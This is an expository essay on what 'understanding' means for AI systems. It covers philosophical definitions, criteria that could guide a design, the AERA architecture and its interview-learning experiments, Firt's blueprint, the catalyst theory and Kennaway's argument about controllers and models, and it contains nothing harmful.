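P. F. Strawson objected that Carnap's method changes the subject. Someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart does not want a physiology textbook. Likewise, Strawson thought, a scientific substitute does not help a person puzzled by an everyday concept. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, handy for a hundred jobs, but that some jobs call for a special tool such as a microtome, which cuts tissue into slices for the microscope.

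That reply seems good enough for an engineer, who could drop the word "understanding" and keep the five tests. Strawson's objection has more force when the results are reported to people who use the word in its ordinary sense. A hospital manager who reads that a system "understands" patient records may assume that it understands them as a doctor would. *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* stays closer to ordinary speech and uses it as evidence. It compares sentences such as "Bob knows his phone number" and "Bob understands his phone number". The second sounds odd, presumably because a phone number contains so little to understand.

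AI researchers have often been impatient with such questions. Simon (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand*, noted that his field used the word more freely than experimental psychologists did, and declined to begin a "barren lexicographic exercise". Sloman (1985), in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, wrote that people who argue over whether machines *really* understand are arguing about "mere definitional matters". Walters, in *Prediction and the Goal of Understanding*, observes that purely definitional approaches have led to no lasting agreement and proposes asking what understanding is for.

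An exact definition of understanding can still fail to tell a builder how to design a system. Suppose we define a program's understanding of falling objects as the share of a fixed list of 1,000 questions that it answers correctly. This definition is simple and exact, and it agrees fairly well with how people would rank students, but it doesn't show how to write a better program. Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness, which asks that a concept support general statements, comes closest to providing that guidance, because a builder needs a general statement that connects understanding with something else she cares about.

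### A label or an ingredient

*About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016) describes two things "understanding" might mean. It might be "simply a descriptive term" that people apply to a behaviour after seeing how well it served some goal. In that case, the paper says, intelligence and understanding are perhaps synonyms, and AI researchers are justified in ignoring the concept. Or understanding might be "a unique ingredient or property" of natural thinking systems that affects what they can do, especially how far they can extend their own knowledge. Then it would be worth studying in its own right, as the paper argues it is.

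The falling-object programs illustrate the first possibility. If "understands" means "scored above 80%", then LOOK-UP understands at 83% and EQUATION, at 76%, doesn't. For EQUATION to qualify, an engineer has to raise its score by more than four points, which she already knew without the concept of understanding.

But understanding may not be a separate part of a system, despite the word "ingredient." Stability is not a part of a bridge, yet engineers calculate it before anyone drives across and change the design if it is too low. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* similarly treats understanding as a property that the whole architecture gives a system, "not a component to be built."

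Researchers can also attach the label before there is any success to describe. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, made fun of colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". He wrote that a researcher who names his main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". McDermott advised him to call it G0034 instead and see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 did some part of understanding. The computer runs the same instructions under either name, so if a claim about the program sounds weaker after the change, the name had made it sound stronger than it was.

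Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, finds the same habit in the names of benchmarks. The General Language Understanding Evaluation, for example, tests only a very limited version of language understanding. Thórisson and Kremelberg (2017), in *Do Machines Understand?*, make a similar complaint about whole fields of research. In fields such as "image understanding" and "language understanding", they found understanding defined as narrowly as identifying a target, briefly summarizing a video, or answering questions.

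### Why a builder might ignore understanding

Thórisson and Kremelberg suggest that AI researchers have paid so little attention to understanding itself partly because two opposite assumptions both imply that a builder only has to get a machine to do its task. Some people think that a machine must understand a task in order to do it, so doing the task proves that it understands. Others assume that machines cannot understand, so if a machine does the task, the task must never have needed understanding.

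Computer chess has attracted both reactions. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) credits chess programs with "functional" understanding of the game, which it defines in terms of doing the task, and points out that researchers then abandoned chess as a benchmark of understanding. The essay finds this pattern throughout the last 70 years of AI. A later example is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The creators of a well-known test of it called the task "fundamental to understanding natural language", and the field has since moved on to other tasks. Researchers did not announce that machines now understood language, which suggests that many of them concluded that success on the test did not prove understanding. They may also have moved on because a test that every system passes is useless for comparing systems.

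Thórisson and Kremelberg argue that success at a task does not prove understanding, because someone can complete it by blindly following a list of instructions, like the man in Searle's Chinese Room. They add that failure does not prove a lack of understanding, since a system can fail for many other reasons. They conclude that understanding is distinct from action.

This shows, at most, that a system can succeed without understanding, which isn't yet a reason to want understanding. The point about failure doesn't affect either argument, because both are about machines that succeed. The man with the instructions completes the task, so a builder who wanted only that would be satisfied with him. The less a system's behavior depends on understanding, the less she loses by ignoring it.

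Thórisson and Kremelberg do better by comparing two systems, A and B, that are alike except that B can acquire knowledge and deepen its understanding on its own, while A has little or no ability to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both predict 76% of drops correctly in ordinary air. Their owner then moves them to a pressurised chamber, where the air is several times thicker, and both scores fall to 40%. A's score stays there, but B measures a few dozen drops, works out how the air slows them and climbs back to 75%. Before the move, no test on drops in ordinary air would have distinguished the two systems, but the owner already had a good reason to prefer B.

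A builder can treat adapting to thicker air as just another task for the machine, but she can't list every change that might occur. To build a system that copes with changes she hasn't thought of, she needs to aim for some property besides high scores on the tasks she has listed. How useful that property is depends on where the system will work. In a sealed laboratory where the air never changes, B's extra machinery uses resources without any benefit.

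The comparison has another weakness. A physicist whose brain injury prevents her from forming new memories could still understand Newtonian mechanics and explain it to a student. She resembles A, at least in her ability to learn. Thórisson and Kremelberg can reply that they meant *general* understanding, which they define partly by the ability to keep learning. But then their example shows the value of being able to gain understanding, and a builder might still wonder what a system's existing understanding contributes.

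Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, make a more detailed case that nobody needs to attribute understanding to a machine to explain its apparently intelligent behaviour. They argue that expert systems, which apply rules written by hand, are essentially databases with an unusual search procedure. Machine learning is more flexible. A program that predicts salaries from experience, education and hours gives each of these a numerical weight, and someone can retrain it if the company changes its pay. But understanding is not needed to explain either kind of program, because both carry out a sequence of computational steps that anyone can describe without mentioning what the data mean.

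Garrido-Merchán and Blanco's argument is strongest against the sense of understanding that interests them most, which requires intuition and raises the question of a subject who has it. It is weaker against the idea that a program represents a dependence relation. EQUATION is also a sequence of steps in a processor, and a complete list of the steps would explain any single answer. But the formula makes it easy to see why doubling the time always quadruples the distance and which number to change for a drop on the Moon, while someone who had only the list would struggle to see either. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco fault expert systems for being unable to adapt when the world changes, which is close to the difference between A and B. They describe it without using the word "understanding", and an engineer could do the same as long as she kept the property.

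### Three conditions for guiding a design

Thórisson and Kremelberg describe two lines of reasoning that suggest what a property must be like for a builder to have any reason to aim for it.

1. She can check for it apart from the score on the task. Otherwise "understanding" is a second name for the score.
2. It makes a causal difference to performance. If she removed it and left everything else alone, the system would do worse at something she cares about.
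3. It names something that she can build or train.

A property can easily meet two of these conditions and fail the other. A programmer could quickly add a module that prints "I see" before every answer, and anyone could check that it was there, but deleting it would not change the answers. A coach can measure a basketball player's height, and height affects the game, but training can't make a player taller. The coach can still pick tall players, and an engineer could likewise train 100 networks and keep the few that have a desired property, so selection should count as a way of meeting the third condition.

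An ability-based account can also satisfy the first condition, which does not require looking inside the system. If a program's job is to predict how dropped objects fall on Earth, its answers to what-if questions about the Moon are a separate check. Freeborn requires reliable prediction, an internal model that tracks real regularities, and stable "bridge principles" that connect the model to its target. A good prediction score would establish only the first of these.

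There is some evidence that people can have a concept and still fail at a task that relies on it. Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, mentions the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon. A person may know they mean the instrument sailors used to measure the Sun's height above the horizon but be unable to recall the word "sextant", and so get no marks for it on a vocabulary test. Roitblat thinks experimental methods from cognitive psychology could help determine whether a machine has concepts behind its words.

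The conditions give very different results for three candidates from the philosophical accounts.

| What understanding might be | Can someone check it apart from the score? | Does it make a difference to performance? | Can someone build or train it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Hardly, in a system like LOOK-UP | Yes | Yes, by adding correct information |
| Knowledge of dependence relations | Yes | Yes, mainly when conditions change | Yes in a written program, less surely in a trained network |
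| Conscious grasp | No accepted method exists | Nobody knows | Nobody knows how |

For machines, *true belief* has to become something like "accurate stored information". A tester checks whether one of LOOK-UP's entries is true by comparing it with a measured drop, which is also how she would mark the program's answer. Each true entry an engineer adds will improve LOOK-UP's answers, but telling her to add more amounts to telling her to raise the score.

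Thórisson and Kremelberg also think this kind of definition is of little use for making machines that understand. They call it "Platonic", which is unfair to Plato because his word *episteme*, in its full sense, seems to have required a grasp of the basic elements of reality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

*Knowledge of dependence relations* is a much better guide to design. An engineer can open EQUATION, find the relation, and change the value of g to confirm that the answers depend on it. Thórisson and Kremelberg explain why such knowledge matters for action. Suppose a program learns that patients who receive a certain drug die more often than others. The drug may be killing them, or doctors may be giving it mainly to the sickest patients. The program could predict deaths equally well in either case, but stopping the drug would save patients only if the drug is killing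 them.

The second condition does not guarantee a better score on every test, as EQUATION's loss to LOOK-UP shows, so the engineer has to say which performance she cares about. The system must also use the relation, which defenders of model-based accounts can accept.

The third condition is harder to meet for a trained network than for a written formula. Chen and colleagues list sample questions for AI developers, including how to design architectures and learning objectives that encourage models of more fundamental principles. Developers would have to be able to answer such questions using a prescriptive theory, and they can't do so from the statement alone that understanding is knowledge of dependence relations.

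*Conscious grasp* currently fails all three conditions. Without an agreed measure of experience, researchers can't check whether a system has it or train a system to have it. Its effect on performance is also unclear. Philosophers call an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing a "zombie". If zombies are possible, an engineer who cared only about behaviour would have no use for consciousness. If they are impossible, consciousness may make a difference to behaviour, but she still wouldn't know how to produce it. An account might be correct without helping an engineer build anything, so failing these conditions doesn't refute the view that understanding is conscious grasp.

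### Tool, object of study or social partner

Chen and colleagues suggest that the most useful account of understanding depends on the goals of the people involved and on what the AI system is for. Someone who uses a system as a tool may care mostly about performance, which favours an ability-based account. Someone who studies a system to learn from it, as researchers have studied chess programs to learn about winning strategies, has more reason to care about its internal model. They think causal history and experience plausibly matter more for a system that serves as a therapist, teacher or companion.

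This is sensible advice about which questions to ask first, but the three conditions are still needed. The doctor with the surprising AI diagnosis is using a tool, but she still has reason to care how it works. The advice about social partners is harder to follow, because it directs a designer towards the properties that are hardest to build or test for.

The AI therapist that has met only one of the two Alexes would treat both equally well, so its history doesn't affect its performance. The history may still matter to the patient. Chen and colleagues cite research on an "artificial empathy paradox", in which people value sympathetic words less once they learn that an AI produced them. Because this loss comes from knowing the source, a designer can't fix it by improving the words.

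However, history can affect performance during training. Synthetic data, or examples generated by another program, can improve a system's scores while weakening its connection to the real world. Repeatedly training models on the output of earlier models can cause *model collapse*, an irreversible loss of performance. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to track where their data came from, even if they doubt that history is part of understanding.

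Many systems also have more than one role. A health service might buy an AI therapist as a tool for reducing anxiety, while patients come to treat it as a confidant. Chen and colleagues imagine a system that could also prescribe medication. They point out that people might agree on all the facts about it and still disagree about whether to allow it, because they mean different things by "understanding". They compare this to disputes over fairness in AI, where conflicting definitions led to different conclusions about the same systems. They hope engineers and policymakers can agree on what counts as understanding before such a system is in use. For the AI therapist, that would mean deciding whether the health service's purpose or the patients' should set the standard.

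## Designs derived from a definition of understanding

A definition of understanding can settle some design choices and leave others open. For example, it might require a system to represent causes without specifying whether the designer should write them in by hand or let the system learn them. The 2016 definition by Thórisson and colleagues is a good starting point because they also describe a working system that they say implements it.

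### Understanding as a set of accurate models

They call their theory *pragmatic* because it concerns understanding that helps an agent to act. What the agent understands is a *phenomenon*, written Φ, which can be any part of the world. It consists of elements:

Φ = {φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ}

The elements include relations, such as one thing causing another or being part of it. *Inward* relations connect the phenomenon's elements with each other, and *outward* relations connect them with things outside the phenomenon.

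In a room that a thermostat keeps at about 20 degrees, we might count the air, the heater, the thermostat and the window as elements. The heater warms the air, the air's temperature makes the thermostat switch the heater on or off, and an open window lets heat escape. These are inward relations. The room also has outward relations, since the weather affects how fast it cools and the heater affects the electricity bill. Someone who knew only the inward relations would understand the room but not why the bill goes up in January. The outward relations alone would be enough to expect a high bill in January, but would give little idea of what goes on in the room.

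An agent's models of the phenomenon Φ, written M_Φ, are information structures that it can use to explain, predict and re-create Φ and to make plans about it. How well the agent understands Φ depends on the models' *completeness*, which is how many of Φ's elements they represent, and their *accuracy*, which is how closely they represent the relevant ones. A model of the room that leaves out the window is incomplete, and one that gives the heater half its real power is inaccurate.

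The theory includes no formula for calculating either property. If we count elements, the model with no window has three of the four and is 75% complete. But Thórisson and colleagues allow a phenomenon to be subdivided into elements in any way, so a tester who listed every brick in the walls could give the same model a score near zero. Restricting the list to relevant elements helps only once someone has decided what the models are for.

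### Four tests on a heated room

On this theory the models constitute understanding, and what the agent can do with them is evidence for it. Thórisson and colleagues propose four tests, each with a score from 0 to 1, and order them from the weakest evidence to the strongest. To try them on the room, suppose that its temperature follows a simple rule with invented numbers:

T_next = T + 3h − k(T − T_out)

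Here T is the temperature now, T_next is the temperature an hour later and T_out is the temperature outdoors. The heater adds 3 degrees an hour when it is on (h = 1) and none when it is off (h = 0). Each hour the room loses a fraction k of the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors, where k is 0.1 with the window closed and 0.3 with it open.

**Predicting.** The room is at 20 degrees, it is 10 degrees outdoors, the heater is off and the window is closed. An hour later the room will be at 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 19 degrees. A system could get this right from records of similar evenings without representing any causes. It could even guess the weather from the heater, which runs more on cold days. Prediction is the weakest evidence of understanding because correlations are often enough to predict correctly.

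*Evaluating Understanding*, a 2017 follow-up by Bieger and Thórisson, explains how to construct the questions. A tester supplies the values of some variables at certain times and asks for the values of others. She can supply causes and ask for effects, as above, or supply effects and ask for causes. For example, she might ask whether the window was open if the room fell from 20 to 17 degrees in an hour with the heater off and 10 degrees outdoors. It was, because 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 17. A system that answers wrongly might still have a good model but be unable to reason backwards with it.

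**Achieving goals.** To achieve goals reliably, a system has to know what causes what. If it knew only that the heater runs on cold days, it might turn the heater off to try to warm the garden. Suppose that at five in the morning the heating is off, the room is at 15 degrees, it is 10 degrees outdoors, and someone wants the room to be at least 19 degrees by seven. If the heater goes on at five, the room will reach 17.5 degrees at six and 19.75 at seven. If it goes on at six, the room will only reach about 17 by seven, so the system should plan to start at five.

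Thórisson and colleagues ask an agent for a plan rather than its execution, because execution also depends on the agent's particular sensors and motors. This requirement excludes the thermostat, which achieves its one goal but can't plan. Bieger and Thórisson also let a system show its understanding by doing the task, so they need a variety of goals to exclude the thermostat. To make sure each goal is achievable, they suggest taking some random actions first and using the resulting state as the goal.

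**Explaining.** An agent can sometimes achieve a goal by a trick. If told to make the thermostat read 20 degrees, it could hold a candle under the sensor without knowing anything about how the room keeps its heat. Suppose instead that it is 10 degrees outdoors and the heater, on all evening, has warmed the room to 20 degrees when someone opens the window. The room stops getting warmer because it now loses 3 degrees an hour, as much as the heater adds. A good explanation includes the window, since that is what changed. Bieger and Thórisson make the same point about an electronic AND gate, whose output is on only when both inputs are on. If one input was already on and the other has just come on, a good explanation includes the second input.

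**Re-creating.** The system has to produce a model detailed enough to reproduce the phenomenon's essential features. A simulation of the room that left out the window would work on most nights and then go badly wrong, so this test can expose gaps that the others missed. Richard Feynman wrote on his blackboard that he didn't understand what he couldn't create. Bieger and Thórisson suggest asking a system to build an OR gate from one AND gate and three NOT gates. An OR gate's output is on when at least one input is on, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A system that had only memorised the usual wiring diagram couldn't do this.

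The order of the tests is plausible but not strict. A baker can re-create bread from a recipe without being able to explain why the dough rises. A student can also copy out a model of bread without understanding it, so the problem remains even if Thórisson and colleagues reply that they want a model and not a loaf. They call re-creation only "perhaps" the strongest evidence of understanding, and they want testers to use all four tests because a system that doesn't understand is unlikely to pass every one.

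### How AERA builds its models

Thórisson and colleagues describe AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, which is a general plan from which engineers can build particular agents. "Autocatalytic" means that an AERA agent keeps adding and deleting its own components as it runs. "Endogenous" means that its behaviour comes from its own goals and operation, so an operator can instruct it but can't control it directly. "Reflective" means that it can inspect and rewrite much of its own structure.

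An agent starts with a *seed*, a small amount of hand-written knowledge. In *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues describe an agent meant to learn to take part in interviews. Its seed contained basic commands for moving its arms and speaking, categories for what it saw and heard, and a few top-level goals, but no grammar. One goal was to please the interviewer, which the programmers defined as getting her to say "thank you" or ask a new question.

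The agent then learns roughly as follows.

1. It records each observation as a *fact*, with a likelihood between 0 and 1 and the period of time for which the fact holds.
2. When something new happens, it forms models, which are small pieces of code that link one observation to another as cause and effect. In our room it might form the model "heater on → air warmer".
3. It runs its models forwards to make predictions. It also runs them backwards from its goals to make plans, so a goal of warmer air would lead it to turn the heater on.
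4. It compares its predictions with what happens and scores the models accordingly. It discards bad models or replaces them with better ones.

Suppose an alarm clock rings just before the heating comes on every weekday. The agent might form the model "alarm → air warmer" and keep it for five days. On Saturday the alarm doesn't ring and the room warms up anyway, and on Sunday the alarm rings while the heating is off. The model's prediction fails, its score falls, and eventually the agent drops it. But if the alarm and the heating always occurred together, the false model would keep a perfect score. The agent could discover the error by setting off the alarm itself, but not by watching.

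Their definition of understanding explains part of this design. If understanding consists of representing elements and their relations, it makes sense to store many small models that the agent can correct one at a time. The tests of goals and explanations are a reason to represent causes explicitly and to use models that a person can read. Thórisson and colleagues contrast such readable models with the internal representations of neural networks.

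However, the definition doesn't require the agent to learn anything. Models that an engineer typed in would count just as well if they were complete and accurate. The emphasis on learning comes from ideas that Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues set out in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), more than two years before the definition of understanding appeared. They wanted machines that could work for long periods without their designers, and adopted the computer scientist Pei Wang's definition of *intelligence*, "to adapt with insufficient knowledge and limited resources".

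Many of AERA's other features follow from those aims. An agent with limited computing power has to choose what to attend to, so AERA prioritizes its most useful predictions and most important goals. An agent in a changing world can't stop learning while it plans, so AERA does both at once. It also models itself, partly to predict its own reactions and budget its time. For safety, Nivel and colleagues prevented the agent from rewriting its own motivations, since it might otherwise escape the constraints its designers had set. This restriction seems wise, but a machine could understand heating without it.

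### What AERA learned from watching interviews

In the experiments, two people held a mock television interview while the agent watched. Each person saw the other as an animated figure on a screen, with a table of objects between them. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms, and microphones recorded their speech.

In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the other person to pick up coloured cubes and spheres and put them somewhere else. Nivel and colleagues had the agent watch until it could accurately predict all the main types of event, which took about two and a half minutes. The seed for this experiment also included hand-written models of what the agent's commands did, such as how grabbing an object links it to the hand, so the agent had less to learn.

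For the second experiment, the agent watched interviews for about 20 hours. The interviewer asked questions about recycling cans, bottles and other objects, and both people pointed at things, looked at them and called them "it" or "that". The conversation was unscripted but used a vocabulary of only 100 words. Afterwards the agent took part in about 15 minutes of interviews, as either interviewer or interviewee, with one of the people it had watched.

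The agent did well: Thórisson and colleagues found only four grammatical errors, all minor, in its 73 utterances. They found no errors in its other skills, which included working out what "it", "that" and "this" referred to, following gestures, taking turns, answering questions correctly and keeping to time. It could ask whether making plastic or glass bottles releases more greenhouse gas, and state that making new paper causes 75% more air pollution than recycling. Thórisson and colleagues wanted the agent to understand the interview. They don't claim that it understood pollution, and these results don't show that it did.

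Thórisson and colleagues conclude that the agent's models of the interview were highly complete and accurate. But they inferred this from how few mistakes it made, and did not measure either property separately. They also had no other system to compare it with. With 100 words and 20 hours of material, a program that stored the sentences it heard and replayed them at suitable moments might also have made few mistakes. They don't say how many of the 73 utterances were new. They describe the agent as acting correctly across the range of cases it had already observed, so the result is not evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation. They also did not remove the causal models, or replace them with correlations, to see whether performance suffered, which a builder would need to know before copying the design.

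They report that the agent clearly passed only the tests of prediction and goals. They consider explanation and re-creation partly demonstrated, because anyone can inspect the agent's models and see how it represents the interview. That seems generous, because a year later Bieger and Thórisson wrote that a printout of everything a system knows is not enough and the system has to pick out what explains the event in question. The first paper calls for more thorough evaluation of both abilities and leaves open how well the approach handles noise and larger problems.

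Still, 20 hours is a short time to learn to hold even a narrow conversation. Current language models can discuss far more topics, but they learn from vastly more text than anyone could speak in 20 hours.

Later work has developed the theory more visibly than the evidence. *A Theory of Foundational Meaning Generation in Autonomous Systems, Natural and Artificial* (Thórisson and Talevi, 2024) proposes that an agent works out what an event means to it by using its causal models to predict what may follow, and then revising its goals and plans. For example, if a parrot squawks a threat at you, you understand the words but aren't frightened, because you don't expect the parrot to carry it out. Thórisson and Talevi call the existing implementation "rudimentary". OpenAERA's *Publications*, the project's own list of its main papers, includes work from 2023 on causal reasoning under uncertainty and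 on systems that explain themselves. In its section on evaluation and demonstration, only two papers are about what an AERA agent learned. Both are from 2014 and concern communication. The rest are about how to test AI systems.

### Firt's blueprint for robust AI

A designer can also start from a definition that philosophers already defend. In *Artificial understanding*, Firt (2023) adopts the view that understanding is knowledge of dependence relations, and adds that one must be able to manipulate those relations in thought. Grimm defends the original view for causes. In Firt's definition, an agent A understands an object O if and only if A has a model R of O, can modify R to produce another model, R′, and can use R′ to manipulate O or draw conclusions about it.

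Firt wants to use this definition to design what the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls *robust AI*, meaning AI that people can count on to apply its knowledge to a wide range of problems. The resulting architecture has 14 numbered parts, some of which are connections between the others. Learning systems, such as neural networks, process pictures, sound and text. The system uses their output to build world models, which are like snapshots of its surroundings arranged along a timeline. Discovery algorithms look for dependence relations in the same output, and a database stores the relations and links each one to the snapshots in which it holds. A knowledge base holds common sense, such as the fact that two objects can't occupy the same space at the same time. A *reasoner* uses all of this to draw conclusions and explain them to people.

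In the heated room, the system might have a snapshot, R, with the heater on and the window closed, and a stored relation between the window and the rate of cooling. To work out what would have happened with the window open, the reasoner copies R and opens the window in the copy, R′. With the room at 20 degrees and the outdoors at 10, it would calculate that the temperature would have stayed the same instead of rising by 2 degrees in an hour.

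The reasoner can also check what the learning systems produce. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the beginning of a story in which someone adds a spoonful of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the drinker dies. In Firt's design, the reasoner could look up grape juice in the knowledge base, find nothing poisonous about it and reject the continuation. GPT-3 is several generations old, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current models, but such a check could help any system that makes mistakes.

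The definition seems to require only part of the architecture. It calls for a model of the target, a way to change a copy of that model, and a way to draw conclusions from the result. EQUATION, the program that computes how far things fall, almost has all three. Its formula can serve as R, and setting g to 1.6 for the Moon gives R′, but a user has to make the change. If an engineer added a few lines that let the program choose other values of g and compare the answers, it would seem to satisfy the definition for objects falling in a vacuum, even without a camera, common sense or a database of dependence relations.

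Most of the other parts come from the aim of robustness. A system that has to cope with a wide range of problems needs to find out about its surroundings and know many ordinary facts, but a designer could provide these abilities in different ways. The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio agrees with Marcus that systems need causal knowledge, common sense and models they can manipulate, but wants neural networks to acquire them implicitly. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Firt sides with Marcus but acknowledges that other designs might work as well or better, so the definition doesn't settle this choice, the largest in the architecture.

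Firt argues against relying on larger networks and more data because machine learning finds statistical patterns, which may fail when conditions change. A system with causal knowledge, however, should be able to predict what will happen when someone intervenes. This argument supports giving a system causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that a network can't learn it from data. Firt says he assumes that it can't.

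The discovery algorithms have the most difficult task, and the definition gives the least guidance on how to design them. For example, in a room with a good thermostat, the heater runs most on the coldest days while the indoor temperature hardly changes. An algorithm that has only daily averages might find that the heater has no effect on the room. A designer has to decide what else to give it, such as minute-by-minute readings or permission to switch the heater off and measure the result. Firt refers to existing research on causal discovery but doesn't choose a method. He also reports no implementation, so his conclusion that this approach will produce more robust systems is a prediction that nobody has tested on his design.

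### Catalysts and Bob's safe driving

*A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* takes almost the opposite approach. Its definition requires as little as possible of a system's internal structure, so that it can apply to people, animals, institutions and machines. The central idea is *composition*, which means turning a list of inputs into an output. The inputs can be almost anything, including questions, tools and instructions. For example, a person can compose the statements "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" into the conclusion "Socrates is mortal."

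The theory also needs a *verifier*, who decides which inputs are relevant to the target and how good the outputs are. If I is a list of relevant inputs and I_out is what the system does with them, then the set S of all pairs (I, I_out) fully characterises the system's understanding in that verifier's view. To judge someone's understanding of why the sky is blue, a verifier might ask what causes the colour. A cleverer verifier might ask to see the Moon's blue sky and check whether the person realises this is impossible.

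Verifiers can also be wrong. Someone who can't tell French from English might watch a language model handle French and conclude that it understands English. The theory allows for testing verifiers like any other system, for instance by asking them why they consider a question relevant. But then someone has to judge their answers, so a builder would still have to decide whose judgement to trust.

A *catalyst* is anything that improves a system's understanding when given to it as an extra input. To test whether a textbook C is a catalyst, we add it to every list of relevant inputs, so that [I₁, I₂, …] becomes [C, I₁, I₂, …], and collect the new outputs. The textbook is a catalyst if the verifier ranks the new set of pairs above the old one. An *inner catalyst* is a part of the system that helps the rest in this way, such as a person's memory of the textbook.

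The main example is Bob, a driver who is bad at recognising or explaining safe driving but has an excellent record as long as he follows the prompts of his car's safety system. The safety system can't drive without him. Does Bob understand safe driving? The theory lets us describe the case in several ways. Bob may be using the safety system and the car, or the safety system may be using Bob to control the car. We can even say that the car produces safe driving from Bob and the safety system, which sounds odd but draws attention to how well the cockpit suits them both.

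These descriptions suggest different ways to improve the combination, such as training Bob, improving the prompts or redesigning the cockpit. An engineer can find out which parts matter by changing or removing one and seeing what happens. Suppose Bob makes 12 dangerous mistakes in 100 trips on his own and 2 with the safety system, while his sister makes 3 on her own and 2 with it. The system is then a powerful catalyst for Bob and a weak one for his sister. AI researchers do something similar in an *ablation study*, in which they disable part of a program and measure how much worse it performs.

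The numbers don't determine whether Bob understands safe driving. An insurance company that looks only at his record would be pleased, while a driving examiner who asked him to explain a hazard would fail him. The theory can represent both verdicts, but it doesn't imply that either verifier is right. Its definition is explicitly a framework for analysing particular cases and supplies no criteria for understanding.

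It does apply the framework to systems built around language models. A prompt that gets a model to reason in several steps can be a catalyst. So can *retrieval*, in which a program finds relevant passages in a long document and adds them to the model's input. Researchers had developed both techniques before the theory appeared in 2024, so the theory mostly explains why designers might value what they were already doing. Its definition of a catalyst is also broad. It includes a tidy desk, for someone who works better at one, and gravity, because nobody could work in an office without it. The theory's recommendation to concentrate on catalysts that are reusable and need few resources is good advice, but the definition provides no way to find them.

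The theory's account of learning is more useful to a designer. It defines a system's *learning ability* as its ability to use what it takes in to update its own inner catalysts. If an image classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon, telling it that pandas are bear-like animals with black and white hair won't help, because it can't use a sentence to change itself. Someone has to retrain it. A language model can write notes about a long document, store them and use them later to give better answers. If we count the notes as part of the system, the system has updated an inner catalyst. The theory calls this use of a model's own output *autocatalysis*, a different sense from the one in AERA's name.

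A designer who accepts this account has a reason to build agents that take notes and revise them. She would still have to choose what the agents record, when they consult their notes and what they do when two notes conflict. The theory leaves building such software to future work.

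## Whether a controller needs a model of what it controls

A simple thermostat might turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and otherwise leave it as it is. It senses only the room's temperature, T, and controls only the heater, h. The room's temperature follows T_next = T + 3h − k(T − T_out), where k is the rate of heat loss, T_out is the outdoor temperature, and 3 is the heater's power in degrees an hour. The thermostat has no variable for any of these three, but it still keeps the room within a few degrees of 20 if someone opens a window on a 15-degree day.

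Many people assume that a device that can do this must contain some sort of model of the room. If every successful controller had to contain a model of what it controls, an engineer could infer from a controller's success alone that it had the kind of internal structure that model-based accounts of understanding require.

### The designer's model and the thermostat's rule

Richard Kennaway, who has built simulated walking robots out of simple controllers, thinks it is a basic mistake to assume that a controller needs a model of what it controls. He accepts that engineers can and sometimes do put models inside controllers. By a model he means signals inside the device that relate to each other in the same way as the corresponding properties of the world. A thermostat has no such signals. It also works without predicting anything and without any information about what is disturbing the room's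 temperature, such as sunshine or an open window.

His other main example is a car's cruise control, which can use a rule as simple as

output = c × (r − p)

where r is the speed the driver has set, p is the measured speed and c is a constant. When a hill slows the car, r − p grows and the throttle opens further. The rule has no term for the hill, the wind or the weight of the passengers. (On a long hill it leaves a small gap between the two speeds, which engineers usually close by also adding up past errors, a method called integral control.) The designer chose c by considering how the engine responds to the throttle, but Kennaway doesn't count the constant as a model of the engine. The equation is an engineer's model of the controller, and he sees no model in the controller itself.

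So the model is in the designer's head, or perhaps in her computer. She has to know that the heating should come on when the room is cold rather than hot, and that the heater is powerful enough. She could explain all this, but the thermostat itself contains none of that knowledge.

The way a thermostat fails supports him. If a candle keeps the sensor 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room, the thermostat will go on holding the sensor at about 20 degrees while the room sits at about 15. A controller with a model of the room might at least detect that the temperature was no longer falling as fast as the model predicted.

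People easily credit such devices with abilities they don't have. When one of Kennaway's simulated robots walked around the side of a hill to reach some food, onlookers thought it had planned the route, but it had no information about the ground ahead. The six-legged version consists largely of 44 controllers that work like cruise control.

### Is any mutual information a model?

Some of Kennaway's critics replied that a thermostat does have a model, because its state carries information about the room. They proposed that a controller has a model of its environment if and only if there is *mutual information* between the two. This is the amount by which learning the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*,

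H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the possible states and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when one state is certain and rises as the probabilities spread out. Suppose that a room is below 19 degrees half the time, so that the uncertainty about this is 1 bit. If a sensor indicates correctly nine times out of ten whether the room is below 19, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A perfect sensor would provide the whole bit.

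Anyone with enough data can apply this definition without arguing about what is inside the device. It also fits how programmers talk, since they often use "model" for any stored value that reflects the state of something else.

Kennaway answered that a thermometer carries as much information about the temperature as a thermostat does, but controls nothing. He would call the sensor's reading a trivial model with one variable, but that model can't explain how the thermostat controls the room, because the thermometer has it too. The rule for switching the heater explains the control, and that rule doesn't correspond to anything in the room.

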